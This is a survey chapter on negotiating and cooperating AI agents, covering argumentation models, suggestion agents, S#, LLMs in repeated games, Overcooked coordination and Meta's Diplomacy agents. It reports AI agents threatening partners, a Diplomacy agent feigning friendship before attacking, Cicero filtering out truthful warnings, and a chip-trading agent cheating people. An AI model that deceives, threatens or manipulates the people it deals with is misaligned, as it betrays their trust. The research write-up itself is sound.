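Negotiators often argue to change what the listener will do. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, built a logical model of this. Each agent has beliefs, including beliefs about other agents, and desires, which may conflict. Its goals are a consistent subset of its desires, and its intentions are what it plans to do or bring about. When its plan needs something that only another agent can do, it may have to use arguments to persuade that agent to do it.

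The model covers six kinds of argument:

| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | A robot will smash another's camera lens unless it helps with a search |
| Promise of a reward | A seller offers free servicing to a customer who buys a video recorder |
| Appeal to a past promise | Parents remind a child that she promised to clean the house |
| Counterexample | A teenager says that studying late is unhealthy, but stayed up later for a party |
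| Prevailing practice | A student fears that baseball will hurt his grades, but last year's star had top marks |
| Self-interest | An employee tells her company how it would gain from paying for her Japanese lessons |

Threats and promises are the most common arguments in human negotiation, according to Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*.

Each kind has a rule for when to use it. An agent can make a threat after the listener has refused a request. It looks for an action that would damage a goal the listener values more than the one behind the refusal, and that the listener would believe it might carry out. The listener has its own rules for evaluating the threat. Here is how they work in a dispute between a labor union and a company's management:

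1. The management warns that if the union asks for a raise, it will lay off workers.
2. The union wants a raise and wants to prevent unemployment, and preventing unemployment matters more to it.
3. The union believes that layoffs would cause unemployment.
4. It also believes that the management wants to save money and has no goal of preserving jobs, so the threat is credible.
5. The union therefore forms the intention not to ask, in order to prevent the layoffs, and gives up the raise as a goal. It may still desire one.

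If the union cared more about the raise, it would ask anyway, whether or not it believed the threat.

The derivation assumes that the listener has a ranking of goals that the threat doesn't change. A union whose members were angry about the threat might strike, even at the cost of jobs. People in the ultimatum game similarly give up money when they refuse low offers. The management also has to know the union's ranking, or it may threaten something the union hardly minds. Kraus and colleagues presented their rules only as suggestions, so a designer could add one for resentment. The designer would then need to know when people feel it.

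The best argument also depends on what the listener can remember and work out. If carrying out a threat would hurt the speaker, the threat won't sway a program without memory. The speaker would carry it out only to protect its reputation, and such a listener won't remember whether it did. A counterexample may work better, because it supplies a fact the listener has forgotten. Kraus and colleagues built a program that uses these rules and demonstrated it in a simulated world of blocks, where agents argued about which blocks to move.

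A later paper, *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips*, formally defines threats, promises, warnings and tips, and adds evidence from psychologists' studies of when each has its intended effect. This evidence is useful for an agent that argues with people, because a threat can satisfy every condition in a logical rule and still fail to persuade.

### What people say in discussions

The main tests with people have been of argumentation frameworks rather than the 1998 model. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2015), Rosenfeld and Kraus asked whether people use the arguments the theory counts as justified, those in a grounded, preferred or stable set. They expanded the study in *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2016), where they also compared the theory with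 a model learned from data.

The table shows the results in three settings. For the conversations and chats, the theory column gives the share of speakers whose arguments all belonged to the grounded set.

| Setting | Participants | Theory | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written scenarios with four possible replies | 64 American online workers, 78 Israeli students | Predicted 32% of replies | Predicted 72% of the Americans' replies and 78% of the Israelis' |
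| Recorded phone conversations | Speakers in 33 conversations about capital punishment and 31 about trial by jury | 25% and 34% of speakers | Next argument among its top three 71–76% of the time for capital punishment, with similar results for juries |
| Online chats about flu vaccination, using 40 prepared arguments | 144 Israeli students | 38% of speakers | Similar to the phone conversations |

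In the written scenarios, people chose a justified reply 67 percent of the time. But each scenario had more than one justified reply, so predicting one of them at random was right only 32 percent of the time. Guessing at random among all the replies would be right 25 percent of the time, and always predicting the most popular reply would be right 43 percent of the time.

In one of these scenarios, the SUV dispute, participants had to reply as the person who wanted the car. The most popular reply, chosen by 37 percent, was that good loans are available. It was the only one of the four replies that is unjustified under the theory, because the argument about high interest attacks it. But nobody had mentioned interest yet, and someone who wants the car has no reason to bring it up. A justified argument can be a poor prediction of what a person will say because it helps the other side.

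When Rosenfeld and Kraus considered only the arguments that had come up in each conversation or chat, the share of speakers who kept to the grounded set rose from 35 to 50 percent on average. Even so, 22 percent of speakers used two arguments that attack each other, which all the theory's standards rule out.

It is harder to tell how the theory compares with chance. The 2015 paper gives figures of 41 to 49 percent for the flu chats and describes them as shares of the arguments people used. Since half of the available arguments were justified, people would then have chosen justified ones no more often than chance. The 2016 article gives the same figures as shares of speakers whose arguments all fitted together. That would be much better than chance, because the typical speaker used about seven arguments, and seven picked at random from a list that is half justified would all be justified less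 than 1 percent of the time.

In other experiments, people judged arguments instead of choosing what to say, and the theory did better. In 2014 Federico Cerutti, Nava Tintarev and Nir Oren found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the theory in most cases. The exceptions seemed to come from what people already knew about the subject. In 2010 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues studied reinstatement, in which an argument becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats its attacker, as D does for A in the retreat example. People's confidence in the reinstated argument recovered only partly, whereas in Dung's theory it recovers completely.

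### Relevance and learned predictions

People tend to answer what someone has just said. Rosenfeld and Kraus measured this by counting the links in the framework between a possible argument and the last one. In the SUV dispute, loans and taxes are each one link from "too expensive", and 72 percent of participants chose one of them. In the phone conversations and flu chats, simple rules based on such distances included the next argument in their top three predictions 57 percent of the time, without any training data.

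The learned model also considers the last two arguments from each side, who spoke last, which side the speaker seems to favor, and whether a possible argument would support what the speaker has already said. It was most accurate when someone made two arguments in a row. In these cases, the second argument always supported the first, and it was among the model's top three predictions 88 to 91 percent of the time.

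Distance was the most informative feature in the written scenarios and remained important in real discussions. Graded strength came second in the scenarios but mattered much less in the discussions. The framework therefore helps with prediction by showing which arguments bear on which others, but the evidence is against the further assumption that people choose the arguments that survive attack.

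The model worked across the two groups who answered the written scenarios. Trained on the Americans' choices, it predicted 76 percent of the Israelis' replies, and 69 percent in the reverse test. But it didn't carry over to new topics and, like the bargaining agents, needed new data for a new setting. In another experiment, 150 people discussed compulsory voting, gambling and flu vaccination, a month apart. When a version trained on two of the topics was tested on the third, its top three predictions included the next argument only 12 percent of the time, far less often than those of the distance rules.

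### Suggesting arguments to people

An accurate prediction of a person's next argument may not be a useful suggestion, since people don't need help to say what they were already going to say. Rosenfeld and Kraus tested nine agents that suggested arguments during chats about flu vaccination. Each agent took part in 17 chats and helped one of the two people in each. After every argument, that person saw three suggestions but had to type out any they wanted to use.

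The table covers six of the agents. The second column shows the share of people's arguments that came from the suggestions, averaged over the chats.

| Suggestions | Arguments taken from them | People who reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two predicted arguments and the closest other one | 62% | 17 of 17 |
| The three closest to the last argument | 47% | 12 of 17 |
| The three most likely arguments | 26% | 12 of 17 |
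| The three closest justified arguments | 11% | Very few |
| Three random arguments | 10% | Very few |
| The three least related arguments | 3% | 1 of 17 |

The first agent, PRH, gives some predicted arguments and some close ones, and it did significantly better than the others on both measures. The researchers think predicted arguments support what a person already believes but can seem unoriginal, while close arguments offer something new but may not fit the person's views.

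People used the purely predictive agent's suggestions only 26 percent of the time, which is surprising because the model's top three predictions usually included the next argument. Seeing an argument on the screen may have made people less willing to use it. The model may also have been less accurate here, because it had learned from chats with prepared arguments and these people wrote freely.

The theory-based agent's suggestions did hardly better than random ones. The agent also chose arguments close to the last one, but only from the grounded set, and with that restriction the use of suggestions fell from 47 to 11 percent. This is good evidence, at least on this topic, against choosing suggestions by whether the theory accepts them. Kraus grouped the result with the failures of equilibrium agents in bargaining.

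The researchers measured whether people liked and used the suggestions, but not whether the suggestions were sound or convinced anyone, so the results don't show that the theory is wrong about what makes a good argument. Someone might ignore a strong argument because it supports the other side, but a tool meant to help people reason well could still have good reason to suggest it.

### Agents that do the arguing

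PRH only advises someone who is talking to another person. In *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, also from 2016, Rosenfeld and Kraus built SPA, an agent that tries to change a person's mind directly. It combines a framework of which arguments attack or support each other with a learned model of people, and it plans its arguments ahead. In two field experiments with more than 100 people in total, SPA persuaded people significantly more often than a simpler agent and did no worse than people persuading each other. An argumentation framework can therefore be part of a successful persuader, although the experiments don't separate its effect from those of the learning and planning.

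Both agents needed a framework of the topic. In the PRH experiment, an expert also had to match what people typed to the 40 known arguments during the chat, because software could not yet do this reliably. Language models can do much of this work and can also write new arguments.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, which Gabriel Freedman and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to build the framework itself. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates the strength of each. A fixed formula then combines these strengths, much as in the SUV example, to classify the claim as true or false. A person who disagrees can change an argument's strength or add an argument, and the formula recalculates the result.

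The researchers measured how often the system is right by testing it on collections of claims with known answers. The SUV example suggests that an agent that argues with people should instead be tested on whether it can predict the arguments they will use. The system could correctly calculate that the loan argument is weak because interest rates are high, and still not foresee that a person who wants the car will use that argument.

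## Repeated games and shared tasks

The chip-trading agent PAL never had to play again with the students it had cheated. Partners who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, which makes cooperation possible even between selfish players. Many other outcomes also become possible, and an agent has to settle on one with its partner.

### What repetition makes possible

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play ten rounds and both know that the tenth is the last, backward induction leads to defection in every round, just as it ruled out keeping promises in the chip-trading game.

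The argument fails if there is no known last round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. The game lasts 1 / (1 − *p*) rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating expects 3 / (1 − *p*) points. A player who defects gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*) on average. Cooperating brings 30 points and defecting 14 when *p* = 0.9, but 3.75 and 5.25 when *p* = 0.2. The two are equal when *p* = 0.5.

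The same threat of permanent defection can support other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average points per round | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | Any |
| The players take turns defecting alone | 2.5, 2.5 | 25% |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 50% |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds, and only the first player defects in even rounds | 4, 1.5 | About 85% |

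The folk theorem generalizes this. If another round is likely enough, an equilibrium can produce almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them, which is 1 point in this game.

An agent therefore cannot reliably predict what a partner will do from equilibrium alone. Suppose the agent plays the first player's part in the last row, while its partner follows the same equilibrium with the roles swapped, so each expects to be the only one who defects in even rounds. Both cooperate in round one and defect in round two. Each treats the other's defection as a breach and defects for good, so they get 1 point a round from then on, although each has followed an equilibrium strategy.

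### An algorithm that negotiates as it plays

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that could settle on a good arrangement with people within a few rounds. They first compared 25 existing algorithms on 144 kinds of two-player game in which each player has two choices. Some well-known strategies, including a version of tit-for-tat, did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the whole set. Regret minimization, the method at the core of champion poker programs, did poorly. Only one algorithm, S++, was among the best on every measure.

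S++ cooperated reliably with copies of itself but not with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, a person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

The researchers then added messages to S++ and called the result S#. It chooses among 13 strategies, or experts, which it computes from the game's payoffs. Ten of them each aim at one of five compromises, some fair and some favoring one player. Five keep to their side of the compromise. The other five also punish a partner who deviates, but only until the partner has lost whatever the deviation gained. The remaining experts include the strategy with the best worst case and a program that learns how the partner plays.

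S# chooses an expert in four steps:

1. It estimates the most that each expert could earn per round and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration, the average payoff it currently considers achievable.
2. If the partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only the experts that fit the proposal, unless that leaves none.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration toward what it earned in those rounds, then starts again.

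For example, suppose the aspiration starts at 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and each update gives the old value a weight of 0.8. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 3 points a round, so S# first tries for a lopsided deal. If the partner resists and both end up with 1 point a round, the aspiration falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, then to 2.92 after the next update. Mutual cooperation now exceeds the aspiration, so if the partner proposes it, S# will follow an expert that cooperates.

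Each expert also has rules for what to say. A punishing expert starts by proposing its compromise and threatening to punish deviations. It praises a partner who cooperates, tells one who doesn't that it will punish them, and declares forgiveness afterward. Players chose from a menu of 19 phrases, which, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, included "Give me another chance". S# stops talking to a partner who keeps ignoring its proposals, and listens less to one who doesn't follow their own.

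In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. The researchers counted how often both players chose the cooperative outcome, defined as the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over their maximin values. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that product is 2 × 2 = 4 for mutual cooperation and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for taking turns.

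Pairs of people did not cooperate often without messages, and neither did people paired with S#. Messages doubled the rate of cooperation for both. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. With messages, the two copies cooperated far more consistently than the other pairs.

People did worse than S# mainly because they broke agreements. Many defected after they had begun cooperating, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs. Crandall told BYU News that about half of the people lied at some point. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their word and kept cooperating once they started.

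The comparison is good evidence that the messages helped, because S# without messages is S++. It is weaker evidence that an agent needs 13 experts to cooperate with people. The researchers showed the value of the experts mostly in games between algorithms, and a much simpler program that did what it said it would and used the same phrases might have done as well with people.

S# also needs messages to explain what it is trying to do. Without them, it often fails to cooperate with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up, studied this problem in a block-sharing game in which one fair solution is efficient but risky and others are safer but wasteful. S# aims for efficient solutions, while people also care about risk and fairness.

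### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models from 2022 and 2023 played ten-round games with one another and with simple programs. GPT-4, the strongest, did well in prisoner's dilemmas, where it was selfish and unforgiving. If a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

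Under the researchers' rules, GPT-4's refusal to forgive isn't an error. The models knew the game would last ten rounds, so the equilibrium is to defect in every round. Defecting also earns the highest payoff against a partner who cooperates no matter what the other player does.

GPT-4's failure in a second game, the battle of the sexes, is harder to defend. Two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When a program alternated between the two activities, GPT-4 chose its own favorite every time. They matched in only five of the ten rounds, so GPT-4 scored 50 points. Following the program's pattern would have earned it 85.

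When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's choices from round five onward, but it didn't act on its predictions. The researchers therefore had it predict the program's move before choosing its own. With this change, it began taking turns in round five.

They then tested both versions with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of each game with one version. In the battle of the sexes, people who played with the version that predicted first coordinated significantly more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached mutual cooperation slightly more often, but their scores were no better. They were also more likely to think their partner was human. Nobody in the experiment played with another person, so the results don't show how either version compares with a human partner.

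Reasoning before a move doesn't always help. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to punish those who broke the group's norms. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. These groups consisted of models, so the effect on human partners is uncertain. GPT-4 probably benefited from thinking specifically about its partner rather than from thinking longer.

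### When both sides share one payoff

If two players always receive the same payoff, neither has a reason to cheat, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two cooks carry ingredients around a ring-shaped corridor that is too narrow for them to pass each other. They deliver 10 soups if both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise, and only 2 if they walk in opposite directions. A third policy is to wait a moment, see which way the partner goes and follow:

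| Agent's policy | Soups with a clockwise partner | Soups with a counterclockwise partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Always counterclockwise | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Wait, then follow | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each of the first two policies is optimal with a copy of itself, and together they do as badly as possible. As with two cars on a narrow road, both conventions are equilibria, and neither pays more than the other. (In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is at least better for both players.)

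The usual way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. Here it would produce one of the rigid policies. Waiting has no benefit with a partner who always goes the same way as the agent, and two copies that both wait would never move. Self-play works well in zero-sum games like Go because the opponent's mistakes can only help the agent, but when the payoff is shared, a partner's unexpected move lowers it for both.

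### Learning from human play in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, including a ring like the one above.

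The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, the second trained in a small population of agents that practiced with one another, and the third practiced with a neural network trained to copy people's moves. The researchers had recorded about 16 human games per kitchen and trained this network on only some of them.

The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with themselves, but much worse when paired with a second human model, which was trained on the remaining games. The agent trained with a human model did much better with this second model, even though the one it had trained with was crude.

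Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than both other agents. It scored higher in three kitchens. In the remaining two, where the human model was poor, it scored about the same as the better of the other agents. In some cases it also scored significantly higher with people than people did with each other.

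The failures matched the two-convention example. In the ring, agents trained without human data usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of two pots, and stood waiting for a soup there while the person filled the other.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the rigid agents, which the simulated person couldn't do. A person who steps aside raises the score, so an agent can score well even when its partner does all the adapting.

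An inaccurate model of the person can also be worse than no model. The researchers built a planner that searched for the best response to its model of the human. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different.

### Training with varied partners

Recordings of people are expensive, but a designer can get some of the same benefit from varied artificial partners. In the ring example, an agent that practices equally often with clockwise and counterclockwise partners averages 6 soups if it is rigid and 9 if it waits, so training now favors waiting. Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent with varied partners in two stages. Several agents first train separately by self-play and develop different habits. The final agent then practices with all of them and with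 copies of them saved early in training, which stand in for less skilled people.

Such a pool covers different ways of pursuing the same goal but not different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which made the soups worthless. The pool therefore also needs partners with preferences that the game's scoring doesn't reward.

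Another approach, described in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), is a method called CoMeDi that searches for conventions that differ as much as possible. In the ring kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and the CoMeDi agent was the only one tested whose average score with people was higher. But people followed conventions less consistently than the theory suggests. Of 5,000 situations that the agent met while playing with people, only 2,349 clearly matched one of the conventions. The agent may have benefited as much from practice in unusual situations as from knowing the right convention.

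Carroll and colleagues had guessed that self-play might work if an agent trained in many different kitchens, because it would then need more general habits. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues found that this does help agents work with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trained a final agent, CECP, with those partners in such kitchens. CECP also learns to predict what the game will look like a moment later, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

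They first tried a simple task in which two players score only if both go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play in many settings earned about half as much as CECP when the partners and goal locations were new. Training in varied settings had taught it to find the goals but hadn't stopped it from forming a private convention about which one to choose.

Seventy-three people played Overcooked with CECP and five other agents in two kitchens. CECP's average score was significantly higher than that of every other agent, although four of them had trained in those kitchens and CECP had not. The players also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

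CECP seems to do this partly by estimating how skilled its partner is. Its internal state roughly indicated how much experience people had with the game. In one situation with artificial partners, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled and likely to fill that pot. With a weak partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be made.

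Zhang and colleagues measured more variety among CoMeDi's training partners than among CECP's, so variety doesn't fully explain CECP's success. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's scores with other agents, but the researchers did not test that version with people.

Other recent work supports training with imperfect partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way coordinated robustly with 40 people in one-minute games. Teams that included a person still generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

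### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This convention works perfectly between such agents, but a person would think the hint was about color.

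A team's score does not always show whether people like their partner. In a 2021 Hanabi trial by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues, people scored about as well with a learned agent as with one that followed hand-written rules, but they clearly preferred the rule-based agent, probably because its hints were easier to understand. Outside an experiment, people can refuse to work with an agent they dislike, so such an agent may be of little use.

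A larger trial suggests that learned agents can be good teammates if their training keeps them from inventing codes. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a trial in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. In this method, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint about color conveys only the color.

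Ratings also depend on what researchers ask. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed questionnaires for such ratings, partly with 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. In the S# study, people rated the algorithm about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, even though it sent more threats and expressions of hatred than people did.

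Most of these trials are too short to show how a partnership develops. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out shared strategies. Teams of a person and an agent did not improve, even though the people adapted by leaving more of the onions to the agent and delivering more of the soups themselves. An agent that is a better partner than a person in the first few minutes could therefore be a worse one later.

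## Diplomacy: planning that stays close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, players need allies but cannot hold them to their promises. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. A player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Most games end before that, and in one common scoring system each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of their number of centers. Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers would score 44, 31, 20 and 5 percent.

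All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so an army can't drive another out of a region unless a second unit supports the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player. If Austria promises to support an Italian attack and marches into Italy instead, there is no penalty under the rules. In the 1980s, Kraus worked on Diplomat, an agent for this game.

### Why self-play fails among people

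Self-play has produced champion programs for chess, Go and two-player poker. These are zero-sum games in which an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy scores also add up to a fixed total, but with seven players an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to be safe, because two players can gain together at the expense of a third. An agent that doesn't understand how people form alliances may lose to players who cooperate against it.

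Language is the clearest example. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that agents who learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The problem also appears when agents don't talk. DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play with no human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played well with copies of itself and poorly with everyone else.

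Imitation has the opposite weakness. A network trained to copy human play learns people's conventions, but in games that require long planning it plays much worse than the experts it copies.

### The piKL rule

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined planning and imitation in a method called piKL. An imitation network first estimates *τ*(*a*), the probability that a person in this position would choose move *a*. The planner then chooses its own probabilities *π*(*a*) to maximize:

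Σ *π*(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*))

The first sum is the expected value, where *Q*(*a*) is the value of move *a*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the planner plays exactly as people do and grows as the planner favors moves people rarely make. The number *λ* sets how heavily the planner is penalized for departing from human play.

At the best set of probabilities, the planner can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This requires the following quantity to be the same number *c* for every move:

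*Q*(*a*) − *λ* × ln(*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)) = *c*

Solving for *π*(*a*) gives *τ*(*a*) × *e*^((*Q*(*a*) − *c*)/*λ*). Since *c* is the same for every move, the probability of a move is proportional to *τ*(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), the human probability multiplied by a factor that increases with the move's value.

Suppose people hold their position 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent of the time, and holding is worth 1 and attacking 2:

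| *λ* | Weight of holding | Weight of attacking | Planner holds | Planner attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 × *e*^0.5 = 1.48 | 0.1 × *e*^1 = 0.27 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 × *e*^2 = 6.65 | 0.1 × *e*^4 = 5.46 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × *e*^10 ≈ 19,800 | 0.1 × *e*^20 ≈ 48.5 million | 0.04% | 99.96% |

If people chose every move equally often, *τ* would cancel out and the rule would be quantal response with a precision of 1/*λ*. In effect, piKL adds knowledge of people's habits to quantal response.

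In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other players do. The planner therefore starts with a guess about what each player will do, applies the rule to each player in turn, averages the results into its guess and repeats.

Jacob and colleagues tested this on records of human games and in games between programs. With *λ*, the weight of the penalty for unusual moves, set to 0.1, the planner predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as high against copies of that network. With *λ* at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than the same kind of search without the penalty.

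### A tournament without messages

Bakhtin, Wu and their colleagues then built Diplodocus, which treats *λ* as part of each player's type. It models some players as sticking to habit and others as looking harder for the best move, and it uses a low *λ* for its own moves. It also applied the rule during self-play, so it learned the value of positions from games between humanlike players.

The test consisted of 200 games without messages, each with one agent and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was.

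| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14 percent. Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. Its lead over DORA is probably not due to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with.

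Diplodocus stayed close to human play but could still be unconventional. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, describes his games against it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Playing Italy, it once moved into one of his home centers, which players usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need, which he read as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

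### How Cicero chose its messages

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, had to talk as well. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in 2022, trained a language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model that merely imitated these messages could have promised one thing while the planner did another. The designers therefore made it write each message to fit an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to:

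1. A network predicts each player's move from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner uses these predictions as the human probabilities in piKL, then chooses Cicero's own move.
3. For the other player, it considers moves that they seem likely to make and that a person might propose, and chooses the one that is best for Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both moves.
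5. Filters accept or reject the message.

Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England, and its next move depended on the reply. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 percent and withdrew as agreed. When England replied with hostility, Cicero expected an attack and struck first. When England accepted but asked it to abandon two more positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet and kept its armies on the coast. Cicero relied on piKL to weigh what people usually do after such a message against what England would gain by breaking its word, and had no separate mechanism for detecting lies.

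To train the language model, the researchers had to label old messages with the moves they implied, but people in those games often lied. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes training the labeling model on mostly truthful turns. The researchers estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" and removed the 5 percent most likely to do so. When experts rated messages in 126 situations, they found 93 percent of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 percent for a model that was given the board but not the plan.

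Even so, Cicero discarded many of the messages it wrote. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, together rejected 53 percent of Cicero's messages as probable nonsense. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intended moves. A third predicted how the other players would respond to a message and removed it if it made Cicero's planned move less valuable. This filter could, for instance, block a truthful warning to a player Cicero was about to attack.

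Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations, against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it ranked second.

### Tactics or talk

These scores don't show how much the messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win.

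The researchers measured persuasion by asking people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. They counted an attempt as successful if a player then gave an order that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 11 percent. Cicero won more than people did but persuaded them about half as well, which suggests that its main strength was tactics.

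In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and three of them could send messages. Meaningful messages gained those three at most 0.2 more supply centers on average than random messages from old games, an effect indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centers. But copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so their messages probably give each other little new information, which makes this weaker evidence about games with people.

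Cicero might have done badly against people if it couldn't send messages. Vice's article *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that Meta found an early version, trained on games without messages, so ruthless that people had trouble working with it. No league has yet tested this by having Cicero's planner play against people both with and without its own messages.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

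The designers wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, said that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Andrew Goff, a leading player on the team, told Vice that Cicero did better when it didn't lie, even if that meant announcing an attack to its target. He thought players who admit they are going to attack are easier to believe when they promise not to attack.

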